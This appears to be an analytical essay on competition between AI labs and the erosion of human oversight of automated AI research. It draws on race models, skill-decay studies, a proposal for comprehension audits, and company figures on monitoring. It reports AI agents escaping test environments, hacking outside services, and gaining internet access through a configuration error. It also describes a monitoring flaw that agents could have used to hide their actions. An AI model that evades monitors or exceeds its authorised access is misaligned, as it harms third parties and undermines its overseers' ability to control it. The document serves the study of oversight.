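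Firms in the model also know exactly how fast the threshold rises. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines what happens when regulators don't know how productive safety research will be. Regulators can guarantee both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline for ending the delay only if they can rule out very low productivity. Labs that agreed to advance no faster than people could follow would have a similar problem. If understanding came more slowly than they expected, they would have to accept either a longer wait or more danger, and an agreement that didn't settle this in advance might collapse.

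## Whether human oversight can be restored once it has been cut

In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, a firm that has raced for years can still slow down at any time. A lab can likewise reinstate a rule that people must approve its experiments. But if its reviewers have spent those years doing other work, they may no longer be able to tell a sound experiment from a faulty one. The rule would then delay research as much as it did before but provide less protection.

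### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They define *oversight capacity* as the ability to understand the research and the staff and tools needed to control it. A company may have capacity that it doesn't use, for example because review takes too long.

A lab that stops human oversight can resume it the next day if it still has the capacity, but it has to rebuild any capacity it has lost. Most race models include only the effort each player makes, so in these models a lab can reverse any cut overnight.

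Automation can reduce a company's capacity for oversight by leaving it with fewer researchers and less hands-on knowledge. The agents' results may also be harder to follow, for instance if they use new mathematics. At the same time, the need for oversight can grow, because agents produce more work to review, may make more mistakes than people, and may increase capability more with each decision.

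Automation could also narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write code have more time to review it, agents leave logs that people can audit, and better models may make fewer errors. Chan and colleagues note that researchers might instead spend the extra time advancing capabilities. That seems more likely in a close race.

To track the gap, they suggest recording how often AI-generated work is found to have defects and how much oversight it received. If defects become more common at the same level of review, the need for oversight has grown. The measure works only after someone has found the defects, so it would give a late warning.

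### What a year of racing could cost

The next table shows what would happen if a lab's reviewing capacity shrank by 5% a month while the lab raced, and the lab could later rebuild 2 percentage points a month. The numbers are assumed for illustration.

| Months of racing | Capacity left | Months needed to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 7 |
| 6 | 74% | 13 |
| 12 | 54% | 23 |
| 24 | 29% | 35 |

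A short race can therefore have a lasting effect on human oversight. If the amount of work that needs review also doubles during a year of racing, the remaining review capacity covers only 27% of it.

Lost capacity also makes oversight less worth restoring. In the earlier two-lab example, each lab wins half the time if both keep oversight, and a lab that cuts alone wins 80% of the time. Neither gains by cutting first if the danger, p, is above 37.5%. Suppose that after a year of racing, restored oversight slows the labs as much as before but removes only 54% of the danger. A lab then gets 0.5(1 − 0.46p) if both restore oversight and 0.8(1 − p) if only the other lab does. It is an equilibrium for both to restore oversight only if p is above about 53%. At a danger of 45%, the two labs could have kept their reviewers all along, but neither would now bring them back unless it also counted the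 value of what the reviewers would relearn.

Nobody has measured these rates for AI research, and the evidence that reviewing skill decays comes from other kinds of work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopies. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors' detection rate for growths that can become cancerous fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures done without AI. The study was observational, so different patients or less effort could explain some of the fall. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials, which are better evidence that AI assistance itself makes people do worse on their own.

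### How checking gives way to delegation

People may also stop checking before they lose the ability to do it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes five strategies that individual users of AI can follow:

- **Reflective augmentation:** the user challenges the AI's answer and accepts it only after reconstructing the reasoning.
- **Collaborative synthesis:** the user and the AI refine a result together.
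- **Supervisory verification:** the AI produces a result and the user audits it before using it.
- **Selective offloading:** the user checks high-stakes work and delegates the rest.
- **Instrumental delegation:** the user accepts results by default unless an error is obvious.

Users switch strategies when their trust changes, when they notice errors, and when checking becomes more burdensome. Those who mainly want more output tend to settle on delegation, and they find errors late because they check so little. Others settle on delegating where it seems safe and checking when the stakes are high.

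Between users, Hila describes a prisoner's dilemma. The best outcome for a user is to delegate while others check. Everyone checking comes next, then everyone delegating, and checking alone is worst. Hila ranks these outcomes without giving them values, but does give a formula for the benefit of delegating:

benefit = P/C + r × n

P is the quality of the results, C is the effort needed to get them, n is the number of people who delegate, and r is what a user gains from each other person who works the same way. Once delegation is widespread, P falls because errors spread and people get worse at catching them.

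The table puts invented numbers into the formula. Delegating takes half the effort of checking, and working the same way as everyone else adds 0.3, whether they delegate or check.

| | Others check | Others delegate |
|---|---|---|
| **You check** | 0.9/1 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.9/1 = 0.9 |
| **You delegate** | 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 | 0.4/0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1 |

Everyone would prefer 1.2 to 1.1, but a user who goes back to checking alone gets only 0.9.

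Hila expects one of three collective outcomes. In *delegation lock-in*, careful users stop checking because they can't keep up with the majority. This is most likely when people see how much others produce but never discuss standards, and no institution sets any. It can break down if too many undetected errors build up. In *stratified assurance*, a minority keeps checking. In *high-integrity provenance*, institutions require people to disclose their use of AI and record where results came from, and they penalise those who don't.

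This model fits the engineers inside a lab better than it fits rival labs. An engineer who reviews every change can look slow beside colleagues who don't, so review may decline without anyone deciding to cut it. The lab's managers can act as the institution and require everyone to review changes. Rival labs would need a common rule to do the same.

The model only partly fits a race between labs. It has no lead, prize or catastrophe, and a ranking of outcomes can't show how much danger would persuade a lab to keep its reviewers. A lab also gains little from working the same way as its rivals. Without the 0.3 in the example, a lab whose rivals all delegate would get 0.9 by checking and 0.8 by delegating, so it would go back to checking even if they did not. It would keep delegating only if its people had lost so much skill that going back was no longer worthwhile, for example if their checking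 now gave results of quality 0.7.

### Why going back is harder than giving up

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models how lost skill can trap a group in using AI. Each person works either alone or with AI. Working alone earns a person an amount equal to their skill, which ranges from 0 to 1, while working with AI earns b regardless of skill. Skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI, and people tend to copy colleagues who earn more.

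A group of experts takes up AI only if b is above 1, the point at which AI beats expert work. In Lambiotte's main case, once everyone relies on AI and has lost their skill, the group returns to working without it only if b falls below 0.32. The first person to return starts with almost no skill, earns little, and often gives up before regaining it. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold for returning rises to 0.49. How fast people forget doesn't affect this threshold, but faster forgetting makes it easier for a group to become dependent on AI.

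A temporary increase in the advantage of using AI can leave a group dependent on it even after the advantage shrinks again. When Lambiotte raises this advantage, b, from 0.6 to 1.2 and then returns it to 0.6, the group stays dependent if the increase lasted longer than about 16 units of time. That is about four months if people reconsider how they work once a week.

In the model, people go back to working alone by copying a colleague or, occasionally, by switching at random. A lab could instead tell some of its staff to work without AI and pay them while they relearn. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) makes this point in another model with two stable states. There, once ability has fallen far enough, removing the AI doesn't restore it, but investing directly in people's skills can.

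Gan and Gan model an organisation that does invest. Its staff work alongside an automated checker, and the organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for. With the best of three checkers, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, so it pays for no routine practice. When the checker fails, staff catch only 21.5% of errors, recovering to 63% after five periods and 71.5% after ten. With the weakest checker, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors in normal times and still catches 75% when the checker first fails.

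The organisation in this example bears all the harm from missed errors and faces no competitor. It still lets human skills fade because they add little while the checker works. A lab could therefore lose much of its ability to oversee research even without a race. Competition would matter more afterwards, when the lab has to decide whether to rebuild that ability.

Gan and Gan also warn that "a promise to retrain is not a reserve", because training takes time to have an effect. If a lab loses 5% of its capacity a month and new training first helps after six months, it needs to start with about 29% more capacity than its minimum to avoid falling below it.

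### How a lab could keep or rebuild the ability

Regulators in other fields require people to stay in practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rule for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. A lab could similarly have staff practice finding errors planted in past experiments. This would take staff time but wouldn't delay the research. In the model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people keep most of their ability if they do 20% of tasks without AI, although that figure may not hold for AI research.

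AI tools could make human oversight easier or harder to restore. A tool that explains an agent's work might help people relearn faster, which makes a return to oversight easier in Lambiotte's model. A tool that only gives a reliable verdict leaves people with less reason to keep their own skill, as in Gan and Gan's model. A lab can find out which effect a tool is having by testing its reviewers with the tool switched off.

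Hiring is probably the quickest way to add reviewers, but new hires must first learn how the lab's systems work. Hiring from a rival also reduces the rival's capacity for review. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automation removes the junior work through which people become experts. Hiring may therefore get harder in the long term if every lab automates.

A lab with weakened reviewers can also lower its threshold for stopping work that looks suspicious. In Gan and Gan's example, accepting false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5% raises the detection rate at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%. This works immediately, but it delays sound experiments, which a lab in a race is trying to avoid.

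### A gate that stops research nobody follows

A lab could avoid much of this rebuilding if it noticed the loss early. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing for the loss with independent auditors, who choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it at short notice. Those people may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer the questions.

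The auditors expect a thorough understanding of the design, the software and the research process, and good familiarity with the results. They don't require anyone to explain the model's behavior beyond what the field already knows. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect.

If the team fails, it must stop developing that work, and the lab must pause any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can be suspended from releasing anything. When an expert leaves, the people extending that expert's work on an important system would have about two months to regain the lost understanding. This deadline is a proposal, not a measured recovery time, but it suggests that Bodkin and colleagues think people can relearn one system fairly quickly.

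A modest number of random audits can detect a widespread problem. If a quarter of a lab's projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

Random audits are weaker at deterring individual shortcuts. Suppose a team saves two weeks by not learning how its agents' work functions, and a failed audit would halt the project for eight weeks. The shortcut saves time on average if the chance of an audit is below 25%. The proposed pilot would carry out about two audits a week, which might cover only a small share of a large lab's projects. The shortcut would be less attractive if a failed audit also threatened the whole unit's releases, and auditors could focus on projects that people seem to have reviewed little.

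No lab has tried the audits yet, so nobody knows whether auditors would agree on grades or whether teams could pass by cramming. The pilot would take three months and require about 1,000 hours of work from auditors and 150 from the lab's staff. Its results wouldn't halt any research.

### Whether a lab under competition would keep the gate

The audits would be a small burden for a large lab. The halts could be a much larger one, depending on how much understanding the lab has already lost. In the earlier illustration, a lab needs two and a half months to recover if the gate stops it after one month of decay, and 23 months if the gate stops it after a year. So as a lab loses understanding, it needs the gate more but is also more tempted to abandon it.

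A lab could also weaken the gate by lowering the pass mark or allowing fewer audits. Bodkin and colleagues recognise that competition creates pressure to do this, but argue that independent auditors and published reports would make it harder, and that a lab's leaders have their own reasons to want their staff to understand the work. Those reasons apply to mistakes that ruin research, but less to a hidden fault that harms everyone later.

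A lab with a comfortable lead could probably adopt the gate alone and stay ahead. Close rivals may be most likely to adopt it if they can see each other's audit results, since openness helps firms hold back together in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the full reports would be confidential, and a lab might not trust a rival's edited version.

Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be an outside requirement that binds competing labs. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. The audits would need this access, but neither promise includes testing what the staff understand.

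## What AI companies have done, compared with what the models predict

Outsiders know about human oversight inside AI companies mostly from the companies' own reports. The companies report that AI systems now do most of the work and most of the checking, while people still make the largest decisions. It is harder to tell whether competition caused this.

### Who does the work and who decides

Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic had put the share at over 80% in May, and in the low single digits before February 2025. At OpenAI, agents were doing 5.7 days of work for every day of human work by November, up from 3.1 in mid-August.

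Agents still fail at most of the longer tasks. OpenAI estimates that in October they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run the models.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of its research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no people). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research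 and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

The jump from 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate how quickly the work changed. By August more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so people could move a lot of it past the threshold just by giving somewhat less detailed instructions.

Decision-making has changed least. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still set the high-level research directions, and that senior staff such as chief executives and chief scientists still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. It is less clear which decisions will stay with them. Anthropic told the US securities regulator in November that it was considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but did not say which. AI can also already lead every task in one line of research without a company-wide average showing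 it.

### Where the review percentages come from

The estimate that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity covers two companies with very different figures. Anthropic does not publish how many transcripts its agents produce, so Pistillo and colleagues work it out:

1. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week.
2. Those are one or two of every thousand transcripts, a rate that Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also gives. The agents therefore produce 50 to 100 million a week.
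3. People review about 50 of them, which is between 0.00005% and 0.0001%, or at most one in a million.

Pistillo and colleagues infer that between 0.001% and 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding sessions went to people for review. That is 10 to 200 times Anthropic's share, but the difference doesn't show that OpenAI is more careful. OpenAI's figure comes from a report in March, and Anthropic's from reports in August and September, when agents were probably doing much more. The companies may also divide agents' work into sessions differently, and Anthropic's figure covers only its most-used internal platform.

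Both percentages cover only dedicated safety review. They leave out everyday review, such as an engineer reading code an agent has just written or a researcher studying experimental results. People therefore see more than one millionth of the research, though neither company has said how much more. Some of this everyday review may be shallow. Anthropic acknowledged in February that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

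Automated oversight is far more extensive than human oversight. Anthropic says a monitor checks every action an agent takes on its main platform before the action takes effect. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions.

### How far to trust the companies' figures

The companies choose what to disclose, when, and how to measure it. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic built its index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorting them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the index will be too high.

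METR's outside assessment of Anthropic, published in November, found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI's part in the research. This supports Anthropic's claim that Claude is doing a lot of useful work, but it doesn't confirm the 26% figure.

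Anthropic redacted some of the key findings from the published version of METR's assessment. Pistillo and colleagues add that the assessment dropped a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety. Anthropic estimates that 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week in July went to safety. That is close to the 5% that Gan assumes in his model, but nobody outside the company has verified Anthropic's figure.

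### Commitments that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its commitment to pause development. Axios reported that the commitment now applies only while the company believes it has a significant lead. In June, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to check on the others.

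The February change is the clearest case of a company adjusting a safety commitment to its position in the race. It resembles Armstrong and colleagues' formula, in which the leader keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. It also resembles the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's first model, where the leader slows down and a trailing firm races to catch up.

These models differ over what happens when competitors are level. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, level teams that know each other's capabilities give up all precautions, whereas firms in the pacing model hold back together. Anthropic's June statement is closer to the pacing model, since the company expects it would slow down if its rivals verifiably did too.

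But a promise like this commits a company to little if rivals are unlikely to meet the condition. Fortune (2026) made this point in June, noting that three of the main labs were heading for stock market listings and seemed unlikely to agree on a pause. Anthropic had filed confidentially for its own listing a week earlier, and had recently overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI lab, at $965 billion. A company could have written the June statement because it wanted to cooperate or because it only wanted to appear cooperative.

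Anthropic also argued that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less, because it would change which lab leads without creating the wider discussion that is missing. Acting alone is also much less effective in Gan's model, but one careful lab still achieves over a quarter of the benefit that all three would achieve together.

### The pauses of July to September 2026

Soon afterwards, two companies each paused some of their work unilaterally. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services (Fortune, 2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

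| Company | What it stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Use of its most capable models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Limited use resumed fairly quickly, but many runs were still waiting on 18 August |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August |
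| Anthropic, announced 31 August | External cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) OpenAI reported the end of the hold on its largest run in its September post *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

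The September pause followed the incident mentioned earlier, in which an agent exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access and the run continued for two and a half hours after a person began reviewing it. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI now trains these models without internet access, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

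At the end of September, Reuters also reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Any halt to development was temporary. By late November, OpenAI was publishing measurements for GPT-6.2 and a further internal model, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

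### Whether the pauses contradict the race models

Even in a model where labs race hard, a lab that pauses briefly while its rivals continue loses little of its expected payoff. OpenAI's two-week pause and its 11-day pause add up to 25 days. If they delayed the company by that long in Gan's main case with three level labs, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33.3% to 32.0%, and its expected payoff would fall by about 2.3%. The pauses would be worthwhile if they raised its chance of avoiding a catastrophe from, say, 50% to 51.1%, or if they prevented a private loss of the same size.

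The actual delay was probably shorter, because smaller training runs continued during the August pause. A six-month pause while rivals caught up would be much harder to reconcile with the models.

Private loss is a natural explanation for the pauses, since both companies acted after incidents involving their own systems. An escaped agent can ruin an evaluation, damage a company's reputation and expose it to legal claims. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident had reinforced the need to keep its safeguards ahead of its models, "including pacing capabilities when needed". By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

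OpenAI had another reason besides the incident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The company's leaders may therefore have been worried about future harm to others as well as the recent incident.

How a lab responds to a rival's accident can help separate these motives. Labs that mainly fear private losses should pause after their own incidents, while labs that mainly fear a shared catastrophe and use similar methods should also pause after a serious incident at another lab. The summer of 2026 is a poor test because OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents of their own. Pistillo and colleagues also cite reports that Google's and Meta's models had hacked other companies, so comparing when all four labs changed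 their training would be more useful.

### What changed after the pauses

The pauses strengthened automated oversight more than human review. For models above a certain capability, OpenAI extended its automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. The most serious alerts now page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This gives people more power to stop research, but it doesn't require them to read or understand more of it.

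OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. With a fixed number of chips, agents could then do about 17% less work. This is a considerable loss for a company in a race, but the percentage stays the same as agents get faster. If agents have to wait for people, they lose a growing share of their potential speed, because human review doesn't speed up with them (Amdahl's law). That may be why OpenAI added monitors rather than large numbers of reviewers.

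In October, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

OpenAI's researchers also recorded 77% more weeks of work on safety and alignment in September than in January, and the growth sped up after the July incident. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, competitors have a reason to move resources from safety to speed, so this increase is evidence that other forces can outweigh that incentive for a time. But safety research isn't the same as reviewing agents' work, and a larger safety team could still leave most experiments unread.

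OpenAI's researchers are relying on agents more. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, up 62% from September. Part of that rise is probably a recovery from the September pause, which stopped internal use of the company's most capable models for about a third of the month. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

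### Amodei's call to slow down

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and asked the industry to support a broader slowdown. Ghaffary summarises the replies in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that labs should rely on independent evaluators and advisers. President Trump called fears about the technology a hoax and rejected new rules.

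A competitor asking everyone to slow down is consistent with the race models, because labs in both Gan's model and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can gain from limits that bind them all. The executives disagree about whether companies need a binding rule. Altman and Huang could be right that companies don't need one if the labs are in a coordination game, but they are probably wrong if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma.

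The White House Accord followed later that month but set no limit on speed. In November, OpenAI went further than the accord required by publishing the perplexity of its unreleased models as they progressed through pretraining, the first stage of training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, but hoped it would help the industry agree on pacing. Altman said he hoped the field could agree on common limits.

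OpenAI gave something up by doing this, so the action is better evidence of willingness to cooperate than a conditional promise. Fudenberg and Koh recommend this kind of openness. But perplexity measures capability, not whether people reviewed the research, so publishing it in a close race could add to the pressure to reduce human oversight.

### Rivalry, or too much to read

Little human review is not in itself evidence of a race. If OpenAI's staff had reviewed the same amount of agent work per employee in November as in mid-August, the share they reviewed would still have fallen by almost half, because agent work per employee grew from 3.1 days to 5.7. A study by He and colleagues found a similar pattern in an ordinary software company.

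A lab with no competitors would face the same volume problem. The table shows how many full-time reviewers Anthropic would need, assuming each transcript takes 15 minutes to read.

| What people read each week | Transcripts | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic reports now | 50 | Less than one |
| One in twenty flagged transcripts | 5,000 | About 31 |
| Every flagged transcript | 100,000 | 625 |
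| Every transcript | 50 to 100 million | About 310,000 to 625,000 |

The volume of agent activity is enough to explain why almost all of it goes unread, since no lab could hire enough people to read everything. But volume doesn't explain why people read 50 transcripts rather than 5,000. Even if each took two hours to read, 5,000 would need about 250 reviewers, which is expensive but possible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

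A monopolist might still stop at 50 if automated filters reliably found the transcripts that mattered. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated its summarising and human review steps, so outsiders can't tell whether reading more would catch much.

Better data could help separate the two explanations:

| What to measure | If rivalry reduces review | If volume reduces review |
|---|---|---|
| Review after a rival closes the gap | Falls, even if the amount of agent work hasn't changed | Changes only with the amount of agent work |
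| Hours that people spend reviewing | Fall, or stay low although the lab could afford more | Stay level or rise, while the share reviewed falls |
| Approval of rare steps, such as large training runs | Passes to AI if waiting for people costs too much time | Stays with people |
| Review after all labs agree to slow down | Rises, even for the same amount of agent work | Rises only if agents produce less |

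The third row is useful because a lab starts few enough large training runs for people to consider each one. If a lab let agents authorise these runs, the volume of decisions would not explain it. People still authorise them, which fits the volume explanation, but a racing lab might also keep human approval while each approval takes only a few hours.

The first row is the most direct test of the race models and the hardest to carry out. Better models often appear at several labs within a few months, so a rival may close the gap just as agents at all of them start producing more work. Researchers would need monthly figures from several labs to compare labs whose leads shrank with labs whose leads did not. They could also see whether leaders or close followers cut human oversight first, a point on which the race models' predictions differ. The two companies currently publish different measures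 for different months. Anthropic plans to update its figures regularly and expects them to shift if labs coordinate on pacing.

Even good data might not separate the causes completely, because rivalry also affects how much work agents produce. A lab decides how many agents to run, and Anthropic had about 30,000 working at any one time in August. A lab without competitors might run fewer so that its staff could follow more of what the agents did. Even if reviewers had too much to read, researchers still could not rule out rivalry without asking why the lab let its agents produce more than people could review.
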